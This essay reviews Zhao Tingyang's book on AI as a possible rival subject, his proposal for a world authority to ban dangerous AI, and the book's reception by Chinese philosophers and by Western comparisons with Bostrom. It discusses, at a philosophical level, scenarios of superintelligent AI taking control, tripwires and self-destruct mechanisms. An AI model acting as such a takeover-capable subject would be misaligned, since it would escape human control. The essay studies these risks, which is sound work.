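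This draws on a point from Zhao's early writing, that individually rational choices may not add up to a collectively rational one. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build a dangerous AI. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both build, each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Building scores higher whatever the other country does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both build and get 1 point each instead of 3. If an authority took 2 points from every builder, both countries would hold back out of self-interest.

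The authority must be able to see who is building and collect the fine from even the strongest country. It must also decide what counts as too dangerous, which gives it a great deal of power. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) describes delegates from China, the United States and Europe nodding gravely in Shanghai at Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI might threaten human survival, but calls their consensus only apparent. Agreement gets harder when the rules have to be written. The European Union already has a binding AI law, but the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* that in November 2025 the European Commission introduced a plan to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the standards being ready.

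The best-known objection to tianxia itself predates the AI debate. In "Chinese Visions of World Order" (2008), the political scientist William Callahan argued that Zhao's system would create a new hegemony, with an updated version of imperial China's hierarchy, rather than move the world beyond hegemony. Zhao's general answer to such charges, which he develops in *All under Heaven* (published in English in 2021), is that tianxia would belong to the whole world and not to China. Its members would put reducing mutual hostility ahead of maximizing their own gain. He also proposes a test he calls "Confucian improvement", under which a change counts as an improvement only if everyone benefits.

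This is a respectable answer to Callahan, but it creates a problem for the AI proposal. A country that leads in AI may well believe that a ban would leave it worse off, and if everyone must benefit, its objection would be enough to block the ban. Zhao can reply that the country is mistaken, since it too gains by avoiding a catastrophe. But then someone has to overrule the country's judgement of its own interests, which again raises Callahan's question of who that would be.

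Zhao's claim that *only* a tianxia system could manage such risks is also doubtful. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 got nearly every country to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government. AI is a harder case, because the chemicals had substitutes and offered nobody a military advantage, but a treaty with inspectors would still require much less change than a new world order.

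Zhao knows that his own condition is far from being met. In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, he describes a world moving beyond failed states toward a failed world order, and he accuses Donald Trump of mistaking a shared community for a battlefield. By late 2026, international agreement on AI consisted mostly of declarations and talks. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of agreeing with Xi Jinping on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

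### Building only specialised AI

In the 2026 interview Zhao makes the simpler recommendation that people not develop creativity or reflexivity in AI. He says they should build only specialised systems, not general AI, and remain the leaders and decision-makers, because otherwise they will become waste. If people did this, no machine subject would appear that needed restraining.

This may be his most practical idea, and it has some support in Chinese policy. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di says that China prioritises specialised, application-oriented systems over speculative breakthroughs towards general AI. But Di attributes this to returns and efficiency, and a country that specialises for those reasons will stop when general systems offer better returns. China's best-known open models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, are already general-purpose language models.

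Zhao thinks general AI is mainly a matter of coordinating other abilities. If he is right, the line between specialised and general AI is also hard to maintain, because engineers with excellent separate systems for mathematics, programming and running experiments would lack only the coordinator. A ban would have to cover that coordinator, which might be quite a small program and which every company with many specialised tools would want.

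Zhao gives the best reason to expect that someone would build superintelligence. When Chen asked him whether people can resist developing technology, he replied that nobody can stop any technology that saves people energy or trouble or gives them pleasure. General AI could do all three. He also thinks that humanity cannot get much further in cosmology, biology or space exploration without AI, which adds a noble motive to the greedy ones. If he is right that nobody can stop such technologies, his advice requires restraint that he has called impossible. He could say instead that they are very hard to stop, but a ban would then need an enforcer, and the proposal would again depend on a world authority.

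Keeping decisions with humans is hard in practice. A doctor who reviews one machine diagnosis an hour has time to think about it, but one who must approve three hundred a day, from a system that is nearly always right, will soon sign without reading and lose the skill needed to spot errors. That doctor might still be the decision-maker in law without actually judging the diagnoses.

The proposal would also do little about boredom and the loss of purpose. Driving, translating, reading scans and writing code are all specialised tasks, and specialised machines could together take over nearly all paid work without any of them becoming a subject. Zhao's leaders and decision-makers would still have something worth doing, but a society needs only a limited number of them.

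## How has the book been received in China and abroad?

Zhao's ideas about AI have drawn more discussion than the book. Other Chinese philosophers have borrowed his phrases or argued with them, often working from essays he wrote before 2022, and a national newspaper interviewed him at length about the revised edition. Published reviews of the book seem scarce.

### Zhou's review

The main response to the book is in English. Zhou starts from a vague doubt that Chinese philosophy can cope with the questions AI raises, and presents Zhao's book as an answer. Zhou writes that although civilisations may clash, people in all of them are entangled with the same modern technology. Zhou credits the book with a "fresh perspective" and thinks the interplay of myth and elegy in it shows the value of Chinese philosophy.

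That last claim is hard to reconcile with Zhou's own summary. The argument of the first and third chapters rests on Turing machines, free will and self-consciousness, none of which is especially Chinese. Tianxia is, but Zhao introduces it as a remedy after diagnosing the danger, and a reader who rejected it could still accept everything he thinks about machine subjects. The book does show that a Chinese philosopher can write about AI on equal terms with anyone else, which is a smaller point than Zhou's but answers the original doubt well enough.

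Zhou also treats the book's politics gently, describing the use of a world authority to limit high-risk behaviour as an important application of tianxia in theory and adding in brackets "hopefully in practice as well". Most of the difficulty lies in putting the idea into practice.

### From an "upgrade" to a "leap"

Yang discusses Zhao's ideas more closely in his 2025 article on the continuity theory of AI. The article appeared in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China*, a leading journal of Zhao's own academy.

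The continuity theory is the popular view that AI develops gradually from narrow to general to superintelligent. Yang compares the real process to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. In the English abstract of *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, he lists a technological break, when AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent; a philosophical break, when it becomes a knower in its own right; and an ontological break, when it changes existence itself.

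Yang uses Zhao's concept of an "upgrade of existence", the opening of a new possible world, to explain the ontological break. He notes that another philosopher, Wang Tianen, built his own account of what AI means for human existence around the concept. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 article in which Wang expects extraordinary consequences whether human-like AI evolves by itself or merges with human beings. Wang's article appeared the same year as Zhao's book, so he may well have found the phrase in Zhao's earlier essays.

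Yang and colleagues also record how Zhao made his related idea of an ontological event stricter. In August 2022 he described one as a new origin for human life and thought. In 2023 he added that it must be powerful enough to change the structure of civilisation and the way people exist. This is closer to a test, but without a way to measure an event's power, it still can't be used to decide whether railways qualify.

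Yang thinks "upgrade" works for AI in general but fails for superintelligence, which would be a new agent confronting humans and no longer a technology they use. He therefore proposes a "leap of existence" (存在的飞跃), modeled on the leap of faith in Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling*. That book reflects on the biblical story of Abraham, who sets out to obey God's command to sacrifice his son. People can trust today's AI conditionally, using its answers while keeping some doubt. With a superintelligence, Yang suggests, they may have to trust it unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

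The objection to "upgrade" is partly about the word itself. 升级 sounds gradual because it is the word for updating a phone's software, but Zhao defines it as a revolution in the way people exist. Earlier in the article, Yang even cites Zhao's view that AI began as a problem about knowledge and is turning into one about existence, and uses it as evidence against continuity. Yang also treats the upgrade as the positive side of the matter, but Zhao does not. In the 中国军网 interview, Zhao calls AI a paradox for human development because it could bring astonishing progress or downgrade people to a life form of low ability.

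Unconditional trust is a real and alarming addition. Abraham believed he was dealing with God and that God was good, and his trust nearly led him to kill his son. People facing a superintelligence would have only its makers' word for anything similar. Perhaps Yang is describing how helpless people would be, not recommending such trust. The same article proposes a contract between humans and superintelligence that would secure an upgrade of existence for both, and people usually draw up contracts because they don't trust each other unconditionally.

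By July 2026 the contract had become the main proposal. Yang and colleagues want a system that monitors for ethical friction between people and machines, suspends any conflict it finds and leaves people to settle it by discussion. It would use a logic with four truth values instead of two (usually true, false, both and neither), presumably so that it could register a conflict without favoring either side.

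Their report still uses the leap of existence, but much more vaguely. Their main example is a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. The case is terrible, but Gemini is not a superintelligence, and Yang had introduced the leap to distinguish superintelligence from existing AI.

In a 2026 follow-up, *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), Yang writes that most scholars have long accepted that AI has ontological significance. If so, Zhao's way of putting the question has become common in China, though Yang's abstract does not mention Zhao, who is unlikely to be the only influence.

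### Less worried philosophers in China

Yuan Wei, a Marxist philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, criticised Zhao by name before the book existed. Yuan (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?"), quotes Zhao's 2018 warning that AI could bring "the irreparable end of humanity", or at least of human history. Yuan thinks such fears assume that AI is a human being with superior abilities. He argues that AI is not human because it cannot engage in "practice" (实践), the Marxist term for the purposeful activity through which people change the world and themselves. Marx wrote that even the worst architect is ahead of the best bee in one respect, because he builds the cell in his head before he builds it in wax. According to Yuan, AI has no such plan and no needs, not even an animal's need for food, and AlphaGo beat a world champion without knowing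 that it was playing Go.

Yuan concludes that AI itself cannot rule anybody, and that the danger depends on how a society organises production. In Yuan's account, capitalist owners would use AI to put people out of work, sell private information and fight wars, and might enhance themselves into a superior class. Under socialism, the same machines would give everyone more free time, and the remaining risks would be small and controllable.

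Zhao would accept much of this as a description of the AI of 2021. But he fears a later machine, which would have to be a subject but wouldn't have to be human, so Yuan's proof that AI isn't human doesn't answer his fear. Yuan also rules out invention by machines because they can't go beyond their algorithms. That was easier to defend in 2021, before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Both men distrust capital, but Zhao also wants tianxia to control power, and on this point his position is stronger. A state laboratory can give a machine a badly chosen goal as easily as a private one can, and a socialist country competing with a capitalist one has the same reason to hurry.

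Qin distinguishes two public anxieties about AI and discusses Zhao's work under the second. The first is that AI without a self will make society severely unequal, and people who fear this can point to their own lives and to empirical research. The second is that AI will become self-conscious and take control, which Qin associates mainly with science-fiction films and normative research.

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, blames films for misconceptions about AI in *阐释的偏差* ("The Deviation of Hermeneutics", 2022). The paper does not mention Zhao. He argues that films need characters, so they give AI a human body and a personality, which audiences then expect of real systems. The results include needless hope and needless panic. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a face modelled on Audrey Hepburn's, though its conversation came from a chatbot. In Xu's view,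 campaigners against "killer robots" forget that people would still decide where such weapons fly and what they may attack.

One of Xu's examples is relevant to Zhao, though. In the film *I, Robot*, a central computer decides to kill some people so that humanity as a whole can survive. Xu objects that nobody can do this calculation for "humanity", because people belong to countries, communities and families whose interests conflict. A system that tried would end up favouring some group, and the resulting conflict would be between groups of people. Like the film, Zhao's two-subject world has humanity on one side and AI on the other, although he allows that there might be more than two subjects. The two philosophers hold similar views on the fear of extermination, which Zhao attributes to an old dread of monsters.

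Xu's technical evidence was soon outdated. He wrote in August 2022 that existing technology could hardly produce a program that chatted in every sort of colloquial English, like the one in the film *Her*, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Wu Guosheng of Tsinghua University calls his position "cautious optimism". Shen Jiequn (2026), in *当AI开始替你思考，如何不沦为技术的“奴仆”* ("When AI Starts Thinking for You, How Do You Avoid Becoming Technology's Servant?"), reports a public conversation that launched the second edition of Wu's lectures on the philosophy of technology. The Commercial Press, which also publishes Zhao, held the event at its Beijing bookshop, but Shen does not mention Zhao.

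Wu holds that there is no human nature beyond technology, because people make their tools and become what they are through them. He concludes that human activity and social conditions will always influence AI, which is not an outside force with a course of its own. Like Zhao, he thinks people should ask how AI will change the way they exist. He advises students that AI can usefully explain a hard problem, but that they lose the training if they let it do their homework.

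Zhao could accept Wu's premise, since he himself argues that language remade human beings. If that was not a disaster, another remaking need not be one. But Wu's optimism depends on people continuing to shape the technology, and the machine Zhao describes would have begun to shape itself.

### The newspaper interview and the predictions

*Guangming Daily*, which published Chen's interview, is a Communist Party newspaper aimed at educated readers. The military site 中国军网 reposted the interview with cartoons by Zhao. In one, "Descartes Machine", a robot says that it is the mind and "you" are the flesh.

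There is little reason to read much into the military site's interest, since Chinese news sites routinely repost one another's articles and this one went into the general reading section. Zhao is also an establishment figure, a member of his academy's elite Academic Divisions and of the Central Research Institute of Culture and History, an honorary state body. His advice to build only specialised AI would still allow many military systems, such as programs that pick out targets, which are very specialised.

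Chen doesn't say which of the book's predictions came true. The forecasts that readers can trace to Zhao have a mixed record. Most of the near-term worries in his 2018 essay have become current issues, but many others shared them at the time. His forecast about questions like the Riemann hypothesis was bolder, but it came true after the interview, so Chen cannot have been referring to it.

The 2022 book's expectations about self-reference and a machine-made universal language held up less well, because chatbots discuss self-reference competently and learned human languages instead of inventing their own. Zhao is more modest than his interviewer and admits that he was surprised by the success of learning from experience, arguably the most important development in AI between the two editions. Chen's compliment is probably best read as a newspaper's friendly introduction to a new edition.

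### "The Bostrom of China?"

Ding introduced the 2018 essay to English readers in a newsletter with the question "The Bostrom of China?" in its title, but he doesn't discuss the question in the text. Nick Bostrom was an obvious comparison because Ding was working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded. Ding had not heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, and a professor of political philosophy then told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Ding mainly wanted to dispel the idea that nobody in China discussed the ethics of AI.

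Zhao and Bostrom both took superintelligence seriously when few other philosophers did, and two terms from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* fit Zhao's proposals surprisingly well. A "tripwire" shuts a system down when it shows signs of dangerous activity, and Zhao's self-destruct mechanism is a violent kind of tripwire. A "singleton" is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and a tianxia system strong enough to police AI everywhere would probably be one.

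The comparison with Bostrom is wrong about the source of the danger. Zhao's machine has to become a subject to be deadly, while Bostrom's doesn't need a self. Showing that machines will never become subjects would therefore answer Zhao's argument but not Bostrom's.

Bostrom's book has been far more influential than Zhao's. It was a bestseller and helped create a field of research with its own institutes and funders. Zhao's international reputation rests mainly on his theory of tianxia, and most foreign readers won't be able to judge his AI book until they can buy the 178-page English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities*.

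Since 2018 Bostrom has moved closer to Zhao's concerns. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would live for if machines could do everything better, which is similar to Zhao's worry about "losing happiness in happiness". Bostrom is more hopeful and thinks people could still find purpose, for example in challenges they set themselves.
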